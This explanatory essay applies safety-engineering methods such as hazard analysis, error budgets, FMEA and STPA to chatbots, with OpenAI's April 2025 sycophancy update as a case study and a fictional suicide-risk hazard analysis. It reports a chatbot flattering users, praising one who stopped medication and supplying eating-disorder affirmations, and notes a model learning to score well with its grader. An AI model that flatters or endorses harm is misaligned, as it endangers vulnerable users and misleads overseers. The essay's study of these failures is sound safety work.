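# How consumer software teams acquire safety engineering practice for conversational AI

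## What safety engineering is, and how web software teams work

Safety engineering is the branch of engineering that aims to prevent deaths, injuries and other serious losses from the use of a technical system. It developed around aircraft, nuclear plants, railways, cars and medical devices. Safety engineers do much of their work before a product is in use. They look for ways it could do harm, change the design, and explain in writing why they think the result is safe enough.

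Conversational AI comes from a different tradition than safety engineering. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT uses a large language model, a program trained on vast quantities of writing, to compose each reply on the spot. The companies that offer chatbots to the public mostly work as makers of websites and phone apps do. They release a new version, measure how people use it, and withdraw it if the measurements are poor. People now ask chatbots about medicines, debts and suicide, which makes the older discipline of safety engineering relevant to companies that never had to learn it.

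### The vocabulary of safety

A **loss** is an outcome that the people with a stake in a system find unacceptable. At a public swimming pool, the worst loss is a drowning. A **hazard** is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). For example, "people are in the deep end and no lifeguard is watching it" is a hazard. Usually no one is hurt, but a swimmer who faints during that time may drown. The definition separates the hazard from the surrounding conditions because the pool's manager can control whether a lifeguard is watching but not whether a swimmer faints. "People are in the water" is not a hazard, because people can't use a pool without getting in the water. "The lifeguard is looking at a phone" is one of several possible causes of the hazard rather than a hazard.

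**Risk** combines the probability of a harm with its severity. At a swimming pool, wet tiles cause many falls, but most result only in bruises. An unwatched deep end rarely leads to an accident, but an accident there can be fatal, and one becomes more likely when a class of beginners arrives.

**Hazard analysis** is a structured search for the ways a system can reach a hazard, ideally done before the system is in use. The pool manager might mark on a plan of the pool who watches each part, then work through the ways a part could go unwatched, such as a change of shift, glare on the surface, or a lifeguard called away to bandage a cut. Google engineers writing for USENIX, an association for people who run computer systems, divide any hazard analysis method into a model of the system, a theory of how problems arise, and a procedure for searching. Here, the pool plan is the model, the theory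 is that swimmers drown when nobody sees them in time, and the procedure is to go through the plan zone by zone and hour by hour.

An **incident** is an event in which the system caused harm or could have done so. Lifeguards take incidents seriously. Mike Doherty, a Google engineer who spent ten years as a lifeguard and trainer, says in Google's *Lessons Learned from Other Industries*, "If a lifeguard's feet go in the water, there will be paperwork!" A **near miss** is an incident without harm, such as a shift change that leaves the deep end of a pool unwatched for two minutes while nobody gets into difficulty. Near misses are valuable because they are more common than drownings and expose the same weaknesses.

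A **safety case** is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies in many regulated industries write one to justify a system to their regulator, and the textbook chapter *Safety engineering* gives the same purpose. In the pool's safety case, the manager might argue that two lifeguards are enough for sixty swimmers in daylight, citing a survey of sight lines and response times from staged drownings. The argument applies only to the stated use. If the manager puts an inflatable obstacle course in the water, the survey is out of date and the argument has to be made again.

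### Safety and reliability

Reliability is the degree to which a system does what its designers intended, for as long as they intended. A system can be reliable without being safe, though the two are easy to confuse. If a swimming pool's rota sends both lifeguards to lunch at one o'clock and both follow it exactly, the rota has worked as intended but left the pool unwatched.

Leveson and Thomas collect real cases of this kind. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off the engines, so the devices disabled the cars when the ferries moved. The ferry system stopped until tow trucks removed the cars. In a more serious case, a pilot fired what should have been a dummy missile at another aircraft during a planned test. The plane's software could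 substitute a missile in a better position when something blocked the selected one. An antenna blocked the dummy, so the plane fired a live missile. No component failed in either case, and the problems came from interactions between components that each met their specifications.

Web services fail this way too. *Constraints and Controls* (Nolan, 2020) describes an outage at the discussion site Reddit in August 2016. Engineers had switched off the program that adjusts the number of running servers because they were doing maintenance on the system that supplied its data. A second program, which kept settings at their intended values, switched it back on, and the site went down.

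The two properties can also conflict. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter from the company's book on running large online services, compares two faults in a contacts app: profile pictures that sometimes fail to load, and a bug that shows one user's private contacts to someone else. For the second fault, Google recommends taking the whole service down while engineers repair it. This protects users, even though a full outage is the worst possible result for reliability.

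Engineers check a system against its design to make it reliable, but to make it safe they also have to check the design itself, including for requirements that nobody thought to write down.

### The web-product cycle

Google calls its way of working "launch and iterate". A web team releases a modest version early and improves it based on how people use it. Google contrasts this with the experience of Peter Dahl, an engineer who had worked for a defence contractor, where a new system commonly took a year of design followed by three weeks of writing code. Some web services release new code twenty times a day. Each release is small, which makes a fault easier to trace and the release easier to undo.

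Web software teams decide which changes to keep mainly by running A/B tests. The team randomly assigns users to the current version or a changed one and compares the groups on some measure, such as purchases or return visits. Kohavi, Tang and Xu, in *Introduction and Motivation*, report that companies including Amazon, Facebook, Google and Netflix run thousands to tens of thousands of these experiments a year. They test so much partly because experienced people are bad at predicting which changes will work. Staff at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, reported in 2013 that fewer than a third of ideas improved the measure they were meant to improve. A team with that record learns to distrust arguments made before release and rely on measurements taken afterwards. This habit matters when the team first encounters hazard analysis and safety cases, which consist largely of arguments made before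 release.

Google's *Canarying Releases* attributes most of the company's incidents to releases of new code or new settings. To limit the damage, Google uses a staged rollout, or canary, named after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. Engineers send a small share of traffic to the new version and compare its error rate with that of the old one. If the new version does clearly worse, they or an automatic rule restore the old one, which is called a rollback. In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests. Releasing it to 5% of traffic produces an overall error rate of 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, until the rollback, compared with 20% if it were released to everyone.

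Web teams use an **error budget** to decide how much failure to accept. The idea comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of keeping large online services running, which began at Google. The product's managers first set a target, such as answering 99.999% of requests successfully in a quarter. The remaining 0.001% is the budget, so a fault that makes 0.0002% of the quarter's requests fail uses up a fifth of it. Developers may keep releasing changes until the budget runs out. Releases then stop, and the engineers work on stability. This settles a long-running conflict between developers, who are judged on new features, and reliability engineers, who are judged on uptime. It works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

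Google does not aim for 100% availability. It says that someone whose smartphone works 99% of the time cannot tell a 99.99% available service from a 99.999% one, and that the extra effort would delay features the same person would notice. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it set a lower availability target for YouTube than for its business products, because YouTube was changing fast and new features mattered more.

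After a serious fault, the team writes a postmortem that records what happened, what it affected, why it happened and what the team will do to prevent a repetition. The postmortem is "blameless", meaning that the writers assume everyone acted sensibly on what they knew, so that people have no reason to hide mistakes. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes a company meeting in 2014 at which thousands of staff applauded an engineer whose release had taken down a critical service, and who had undone it within four minutes. Google traces the blameless approach to healthcare and avionics, so web companies have borrowed from safety-critical industries before, though they adapted what they borrowed to their own concerns. The usual triggers for a postmortem at Google are downtime, lost data, an emergency intervention, a slow repair and a failure of monitoring. The list does not include an injury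 to a user from a service that was running normally, although anyone with a stake in the matter may ask for a postmortem.

A separate department has usually handled harm of that sort. Large consumer platforms employ trust and safety teams, which write the rules on what users may post, review complaints, remove material and close accounts. These teams deal mainly with abuse, meaning what some users do to others through the product. The engineers who build and release the product often work elsewhere in the company and are judged on different metrics.

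### Why the cycle suited web products

All these practices expose some users to faults so that the team can find them. This is reasonable when a fault means a page that fails to load, since the user can reload it and the team can restore the old version within minutes. Google writes that most of its products operate where "lives are not directly at risk if something goes wrong", which allows it to use an error budget to make changes faster. It adds that aviation and medicine warrant a more conservative approach.

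The condition never held in every case. Nobody can take back private data once a stranger has read it, and Google's engineers now name privacy breaches and data loss among the failures for which the error budget has to be zero. But the condition held well enough for search results and video that a generation of engineers could rely on fixing failures quickly instead of anticipating them.

### What is different about a chatbot

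Chatbot companies have kept the cycle and invested in it. In September 2025 OpenAI bought Statsig, which sells A/B testing tools, and put its founder in charge of engineering for ChatGPT. The announcement, *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), promises safe and useful tools and lists "fast iteration" among their requirements.

Chatbots are harder to test because their output is open-ended. A tester can't list every possible reply, as they could list the buttons on a shopping site, because each reply depends on everything the user has typed so far. This weakens staged rollouts in particular. For an ordinary web service, Google recommends watching response times and the status codes a server uses to report success or failure. But a chatbot reply that tells someone to double a dose of heart medicine can arrive promptly with a success code. Google also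 notes that a canary needs more traffic when requests are less alike, and conversations vary widely. A fault that appears only in long conversations with people in crisis could pass through a trial on 5% of users without visibly changing the averages.

Harm from a chatbot can also happen in private, and it can be permanent. On a social network, other people see a dangerous post and report it, but in a chatbot conversation the only witness is the user, who may not recognise bad advice or may be in no state to complain. Rolling back to the earlier model does nothing for a person who has already acted on what the later one wrote. A service that handles a billion messages a day with a target of 99.99% can fail 100,000 times daily and stay within its error budget. Few people will care if those failures are blank screens, but if even a small fraction of them encourage self-harm, meeting the target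 does not show that the service is safe.

A single change can also have wider effects in a model than in a web product. Web engineers try to keep each release small and self-contained, so that a new checkout page doesn't affect the search box. A model isn't partitioned this way. Further training adjusts the numbers that produce all its answers, so an update meant to improve its tone may alter what it writes about medication. Staging the rollout slows the spread of a flaw, but once the rollout is complete, every user is talking to the flawed model.

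The division of labour between teams also suits conversational AI poorly. A trust and safety team looks for users who misuse the product, and a reliability team looks for outages. When a chatbot that is running normally writes something harmful to a user who has broken no rules, neither team is clearly responsible.

The web cycle is still useful for safety. A company that can replace a faulty model within hours is better placed than a manufacturer that has to recall a machine. In *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, lists A/B testing, continuous delivery and detailed monitoring among the practices it saw at companies developing digital health products, and argues that swift updates can reduce risk. But the web cycle lacks the safety work that comes before release, and its measurements detect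 server failures but not harm to people.

### A measure of adoption

Companies can announce a safety practice long before it affects anything they do, so it helps to have a way of telling how far adoption has gone. The same FDA report, which closed a pilot scheme for appraising software companies as well as their products, describes three levels of maturity:

1. The organisation can demonstrate that its people follow a documented process.
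2. It can identify measurements that it collects from the process, monitors, and uses to support safety.
3. It can point to specific occasions on which those measurements led it to improve the process and the safety of the product.

The pool reaches the first level when lifeguards fill in a form after every rescue, and the second when a manager counts the forms by hour and place. It reaches the third when the manager sees from the counts that rescues cluster beside the slide in the late afternoon and moves a lifeguard's chair there.

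The FDA offered these as "some levels" it had observed, and did not test them as a formal scale. They describe an organisation's habits, so a company with a dangerous product could still score well. They also mean little unless applied to a specific practice. A web company may be at the third level for uptime, with a years-long record of halting releases when an error budget runs out, and have no process for hazard analysis. Many public commitments do not demonstrate even the first level, because it requires evidence that people follow the process, and a published policy does not provide that.

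## How a chatbot update is approved: ChatGPT's sycophancy failure of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within a week. Researchers use the term **sycophancy** for a model's tendency to agree with people and praise them even when they are wrong or in danger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company approves updates and how this one passed. The episode is a good test of the web-product cycle because OpenAI used automated evaluations, expert reviewers, A/B tests and a rollback procedure.

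### The approval process

By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in about a year. For each update, OpenAI's staff developed many small adjustments, tested them separately, and combined the successful ones into a single candidate update.

OpenAI adjusts ChatGPT's models in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a vast body of text. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a set of **reward signals** scores the answers, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The model's behaviour depends on the relative weight of each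 signal.

The candidate then goes through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of prompts and score its mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for usefulness.
- In spot checks, experienced staff talk to the model at length and judge whether its answers feel right. OpenAI's informal name for these is "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations include the blocking evaluations, which a model must pass before release. In May 2025 these dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health, but it used its tests for deception and invented facts more to follow progress than to stop a launch. The most advanced models get further tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.
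- In a small A/B test, OpenAI compares users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they use the product.

The blocking evaluations' focus on malicious users matched that of a trust and safety team, and left ordinary users less well covered.

### How the update passed

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

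A hypothetical example shows how changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose a user proposes a bad business plan, and the model can reply honestly or flatter the user. The main signal scores the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have 10%, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. A change that moves ten percentage points of weight to user ratings leaves it ahead, by 0.74 to 0.66, so the change looks harmless. Three such changes cut the main signal's weight to 60%, and the flattering reply then scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI's real changes were more varied, but they followed the same pattern as the case of the rental cars stranded on ferries.

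The combined model did well in most offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it, and no deployment evaluation tracked it. Some expert testers did report that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh their concerns against the favorable results, and it released the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", a decision it later called "the wrong call".

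For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI tested a handful of candidates on users, who preferred the answers of one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Staff opened a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. These objections were more precise than "slightly off". The reporters also place the spot check after the A/B test, whereas OpenAI lists it before. In either order, OpenAI knew of the team's objection when it decided to release the update.

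OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April. It spent the next two days watching usage and feedback, while users complained publicly about the flattery. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving acceptably. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 29 April that the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

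That is a fast repair by the standards of most industries, but the staged rollout lasted only about a day, so the new model had reached everyone before OpenAI understood the problem. The rollback returned users to the version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Without a test for sycophancy, it could not measure how much safer the March version was.

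### Reactions to the disclosure and the decision

OpenAI first explained the failure on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributing it to too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), called this explanation "relatively thin". He much preferred OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. In a post with the same title, he compared it to a good postmortem for an outage, except that the fault lay in a chatbot's personality. He thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests override the spot checks.

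The comparison with a postmortem is mostly fair, because OpenAI gave a timeline, causes and planned changes, and admitted a bad decision. It wrote much less about the effects on people, and didn't say how many replies were dangerous or how many users received them.

Four former technologists from US government agencies were more critical in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). They cite a user who reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, to whom ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". They fault OpenAI for releasing the update even though its testers had raised concerns and its Model Spec expressly prohibits sycophancy. They ask who authorised the release, and criticise OpenAI for publishing only high-level summaries of its fixes and arranging no independent check of them. They also list cuts to safety staff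 and testing time in the preceding year, but do not show that these caused the failure.

OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test is the hardest part of the failure to excuse, because the need for one was foreseeable. Its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and OpenAI itself had already named sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid.

### What an A/B test cannot show

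In a preference test, a harmful answer counts as a success if the user likes it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report of a person who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. Someone who really had the disorder might well have given the answer a thumbs-up, since it was exactly what they asked for. A larger test would not help, because it would only measure the same approval more precisely.

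The April test was also flawed because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had already used to help train the model. If users rate flattering answers more highly, the test will tend to favor the same flattery that the training rewarded.

Usage is no safer as a measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, because unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more. But a company that counts daily return as success cannot tell a satisfied user from a dependent one. The test may also end before harm appears, since a user who stops taking medication on a chatbot's encouragement may feel pleased that day and fall ill weeks later.

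Rare harms are also hard to detect from approval ratings. Suppose a new version encourages a dangerous delusion in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and the company tests it on 50,000. About five of those conversations would contain the harm. Suppose also that every user rates the conversation and 70% approve. If all five affected users switched from approval to disapproval, the approval rate would fall by 0.01 of a percentage point, while chance variation in a sample of this size is about 0.2 of a point. If the new version also pleased other users enough to raise approval by one point, the company would see 500 more approvals and conclude that the new version was better.

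Counting the harmful conversations directly is better, but it needs a lot of data. If the old version causes the same harm half as often, a comparison group of 50,000 conversations would contain two or three cases against the new version's five, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling, the company would need nearly half a million conversations in each group. It would also have to find the cases, and an automatic classifier that wrongly flags 1 conversation in 1,000 would add about 50 false alarms to the five real ones. Once released to a service with 100 million conversations a day, the new version would cause 10,000 cases daily at the same rate.

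OpenAI has run into this limit. It began measuring undesirable replies during A/B tests, and reported some results in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The measurements have wide error bars because such replies are rare in sensitive conversations and the tests are small. OpenAI therefore continues to measure after launch, when it has more data but the model has already been released to users.

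An average can also hide a problem that is common in one kind of conversation. Anthropic studied conversations in which people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance, and found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality, according to a passage from the company that Willison quoted in May 2026.

The flattery of April 2025 was common enough that users noticed it within two days. A small A/B test could have caught it if OpenAI had measured sycophancy as well as approval. The rarest and most serious failures need deliberately difficult test conversations, which a team can write only after thinking about what might go wrong. OpenAI's offline tests for mental health now take this approach. They typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models, and check whether the new model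 continues in the same way.

### The six promised changes

OpenAI promised six changes to its process in May 2025. Readers can easily track some of them through its later publications but can't see what happened to the others.

| Promised change | Status by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch, and treat problems with it as grounds for blocking | New tests in place; impossible to tell whether they block ordinary ChatGPT releases |
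| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase for volunteers in some cases | Impossible to tell |
| Give spot checks and interactive testing more weight | Impossible to tell |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Kept |
| Evaluate better whether models follow the Model Spec | Kept for sycophancy in 2025; impossible to tell for later releases |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain known limitations | Announcements kept; limitations explained unevenly |

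The clearest progress is in testing. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published sycophancy results in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its report on the model's safety tests. On a scale where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. This offline result is a little less convincing because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, and a model can learn to score well with a particular grader. Early A/B tests provide better evidence. In a random sample of real replies, sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. By the FDA's three levels of maturity, this is a third-level result for one specific behaviour, because OpenAI measured a problem and changed the product in response.

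In October 2025 OpenAI created evaluations for emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot) and for other mental health situations, as it reported in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. By November it had made both part of its safety review before each release. By August 2026 it was using simulated users who respond to what the model writes, so a test conversation can deteriorate as a real one might.

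It is harder to tell whether a bad result can stop a release. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 launch post, quoted in Dataconomy's *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (2025), that the new personalities all "meet or exceed our bar" on sycophancy. Later that month OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that the company had not explained how new touches of praise, such as "Good question", differed from sycophancy. OpenAI's statements suggest that it had begun to check for sycophancy before each change, but they do not show how demanding its bar was.

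OpenAI went ahead with two later releases despite worse scores. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor in offline tests of mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI released it and promised to investigate further. The more serious case came in August 2026, when OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday model with two new ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in the simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of unacceptable replies tripled, from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9% with Sol. OpenAI called the increase statistically significant, but released the model because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad replies. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

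In that decision, as in April 2025, a reassuring trial on users outweighed a warning before release. Unlike the earlier trial, the 2026 trial looked for harmful replies rather than approval. The simulated conversations were also deliberately harsh, and the new model still did better on them than the version OpenAI had released in May 2026. But OpenAI had explained that small trials measure rare harms poorly, and had promised to block launches when proxy measurements showed a problem, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". The release is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of that promise.

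OpenAI now requires a model to pass some tests of its behaviour before the company's own staff may use it widely as a coding agent, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI introduced these tests because of the model's ability to attack computer systems, a different concern from how ChatGPT treats a distressed user.

There is now less evidence on the Model Spec promise. The August 2026 card has no section on sycophancy, although GPT-5's card had one a year earlier. OpenAI may have run the test without publishing the result. Users' impressions can't replace a published result. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users find the flattery as bad as ever, but the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise.

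The public can see little evidence of the alpha phase or of the greater weight given to spot checks. OpenAI promised the alpha phase only "in some cases", so it could skip the phase for a particular release without breaking the promise. The GPT-5.1 addendum, for example, covers fixed tests and A/B tests but mentions neither volunteers nor the opinions of expert testers. To show that spot checks now count for more, OpenAI would need to describe a release that it delayed because its testers were uneasy. Commercial pressure against such caution has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

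OpenAI has become more open about small changes. It released the April 2025 update with little notice because it expected the effects to be subtle. But on 22 January 2026, it announced in its *Model Release Notes* a change to the system prompt that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. It announced another adjustment of tone on 10 February, three days before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it was still listing new models in its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* in October 2026. It is less consistent about explaining limitations. The January entry describes the intended improvement and no drawbacks, while the system cards for larger releases report where a model has become worse.

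In November 2025 three former officials of US consumer protection agencies, writing for Georgetown Law, argued that occasional snapshots based on measures the company chooses are not enough. They asked AI companies to publish safety test results, including those for sycophancy, before each rollout, and to document who authorised it. With such a record for the August 2026 release, outsiders could see what result on the self-harm test, if any, would have made OpenAI hold the model back.

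## How to analyse the hazards of a chatbot

OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm can catch only the failures that somebody thought to simulate. Hazard analysis gives a team a method for thinking of possible failures. Engineers have used Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s, and it suits machines whose parts wear out or break. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is much newer, and its inventors designed it to cover accidents in which every part works.

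The same example illustrates both methods. An adult opens a general-purpose chatbot at nine in the evening for help with a job application. The conversation continues for hours and turns to a divorce, debts and lack of sleep. At eleven the user writes that everyone would be better off without them. At one in the morning they ask for help with a letter to each of their children. The conversation, the chatbot's design and the scores below are all fictional.

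### FMEA: looking for parts that fail

An FMEA begins with a list of the system's parts, or of the steps in a process. For each one, the analyst writes down the ways it could go wrong, which engineers call failure modes. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe the rest of the procedure. The analyst records the effect of each failure mode, its cause, and any existing check that would reveal it. The analyst then gives three scores from 1 to 10:

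- Severity is how bad the effect would be.
- Occurrence is how likely the failure is to happen.
- Detection is how hard the failure is to notice, so a higher score means harder to detect.

The team multiplies the three scores to get a **risk priority number** from 1 to 1,000, then works on the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

Suppose the chatbot handles each message in three steps. A classifier, which is a small program that sorts text into categories, checks the message for signs of suicide risk. The language model writes a reply. If the classifier has raised a flag, the app also shows a panel with the phone number of a crisis line. Part of the FMEA might look like this:

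| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier checks message | Misses an indirect statement of suicidal intent | User at risk gets no offer of help | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Model writes reply | Sends a stock crisis message to someone who is grieving but not suicidal | User feels dismissed and stops confiding | 6 | 6 | 6 | 216 |
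| Model writes reply | Agrees with a suicidal user that there is no hope | User moves closer to suicide | 10 | 2 | 9 | 180 |
| App shows panel | Panel fails to load | User at risk sees no phone number | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 |

The detection score is useful for a web company because it shows which failures the company's existing monitoring would miss. A panel that fails to load produces a server error that engineers will see within minutes, while a missed statement of intent is about as severe but produces no error.

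Multiplying the scores, however, can rank hazards misleadingly. The missed statement of intent and the tactless stock message both score 216, although the first could lead to a death and the second mostly hurts feelings. The worst failure in the table, in which the model encourages a suicidal user's despair, ranks below both. This happens because the scores are rankings, but the formula multiplies them as if they were quantities. A severity of 9 is not one and a half times as bad as a severity of 6, yet the formula treats it that way, so a minor failure can match a severe one by being more common. Small disagreements between analysts can also change the result a lot. If a second analyst gives the missed statement an occurrence score of 4 instead of 3, its total rises by a third, to 288.

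A team can avoid the worst of this by dealing with every failure of severity 9 or 10 before it looks at the product of the scores. Aftab (2025), in *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, also ranked hazards by severity, because an early analysis has little data on likelihood. The system was a research chatbot that calculates a daily insulin dose for women with diabetes in pregnancy from their weight and trimester. Aftab used a method related to FMEA, in which the analyst applies guide words, such as "no", "less" and "other than", to each message in the conversation. By applying "other than" to the message about weight, Aftab found that a user might give her weight in pounds and the chatbot might read it as kilograms. If the dose is proportional to weight, she would get 2.2 times the right amount of insulin. Aftab rated this outcome catastrophic and proposed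 that the chatbot ask for the weight in kilograms and repeat the figure back before calculating.

FMEA has a deeper limitation, which better scoring would not fix. It directs the analyst to look for a step that fails, so it can miss hazards that arise when every part of the chatbot works as its designers intended. This may happen when the user asks for letters to their children at one in the morning. The classifier checks one message at a time, and this one contains no sign of risk, so the panel stays hidden and the model writes warm, well-phrased letters. An experienced analyst might think of this case and add it to the table, but the procedure would not lead them to it.

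### STPA: losses and hazards

STPA starts from the outcomes to avoid and works back to their causes. Leveson and Thomas treat safety as a problem of control. Someone or something has to keep the system out of hazardous states, and needs the authority and information to do it.

The analysis has four steps, and in the first the team names the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. For the chatbot, the losses might be:

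- L1: a user dies or suffers an injury.
- L2: a user's private disclosures reach people who should not have them.

The hazards are states of the whole service, and each one carries a label for the loss it could cause:

- H1: the service is in conversation with a suicidal user who has no usable route to human help (L1).
- H2: the service is giving a suicidal user encouragement or practical help towards suicide (L1).
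- H3: someone with no need to know can read a user's account of a crisis (L2).

As in the swimming pool example, the list leaves out conditions the company cannot prevent ("a user has suicidal thoughts") and individual causes ("the classifier misses a message"). Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the hazard should specify what unsafe means. They suggest stopping at about seven to ten hazards and adding detail later.

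The team turns each hazard into a safety constraint by stating what the service must do to prevent it. For H1, the service must give a suicidal user a usable route to human help. For H3, it must keep accounts of a crisis from people with no need to know. Writing both constraints down early shows where they conflict. Alerting relatives or the police when a user seems suicidal may reduce H1 but risks creating H3.

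### The control structure

In the second step, the team draws a **control structure**, a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back. Here it is as a table, with the greatest authority at the top:

| Controller | What it directs | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Managers and policy staff | Set the rules for crisis conversations and approve releases | Test results, complaints, usage figures |
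| Training team | Turns the rules into training examples and reward signals | Evaluation scores, user ratings |
| Crisis safeguards | Show the crisis panel and switch the model to more cautious instructions | The user's latest message |
| Model | Replies to the user and offers crisis help | The conversation so far |
| User | Decides whether to call someone, keep talking or stop | Replies, the panel, people nearby |

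The diagram shows only that a channel of authority exists. A model may still not follow its instructions, and a user may ignore every offer of help. In the later steps, analysts examine how the channel could go wrong.

Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram can be enough to reveal a flaw. In this diagram, the company learns nothing about what happens to the user after the conversation. A user who stops typing may have gone to bed, phoned a friend or attempted suicide, and the company's logs look the same in each case. The managers who wrote the rules for crisis conversations therefore cannot tell from their own data whether the rules work. They would need another source, such as a follow-up study of users who agree to take part.

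### Unsafe control actions

The third step is the core of the method. An **unsafe control action** is something a controller does, or fails to do, that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds, and the analyst checks every control action in the diagram against all four. For the action "offer crisis help", the results might be:

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
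|---|---|---|
| Not given | The model does not offer crisis help when the user writes that everyone would be better off without them (H1) | The model must offer help when a user expresses suicidal thoughts indirectly |
| Given wrongly | The model offers crisis help through a phone line that does not serve the user's country (H1) | The model must offer only services the user can reach |
| Given too late | The model first offers crisis help twenty messages after the user mentions suicide (H1) | The model must offer help in its next reply |
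| Stopped too soon | The model offers crisis help once, then drops the subject while the user is still at risk (H1) | The model must keep help in view while the risk lasts |

The context is essential because offering crisis help is not dangerous in itself. Without it, the team would have nothing to design against or test.

"Stopped too soon" applies only to actions that last for some time. If "offer crisis help" means showing a panel once, the analyst marks that cell as not applicable and counts a missing second panel as help not given. If it means supporting the user through the rest of the conversation, the help can stop too soon. It can also last too long, for instance if the model keeps repeating a phone number to someone who has said that a friend has arrived and is staying the night.

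Linking each entry to a hazard helps check the analyst's work. Suppose someone proposes adding "the model offers crisis help to a novelist who is writing a scene about suicide". This is irritating, but it does not lead to H1, H2 or H3. Under the rules of STPA, an entry that leads to no hazard may mean that a hazard is missing. The team might decide that frequent false alarms teach people to ignore the panel, and add a hazard to cover that. Otherwise, it can leave the problem to the product designers.

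The analyst also keeps an entry when a safeguard already exists. For example, if the app lists crisis lines in its help menu, the analyst still records that the model failed to offer help, because in the worst case the user never opens the menu.

### Loss scenarios

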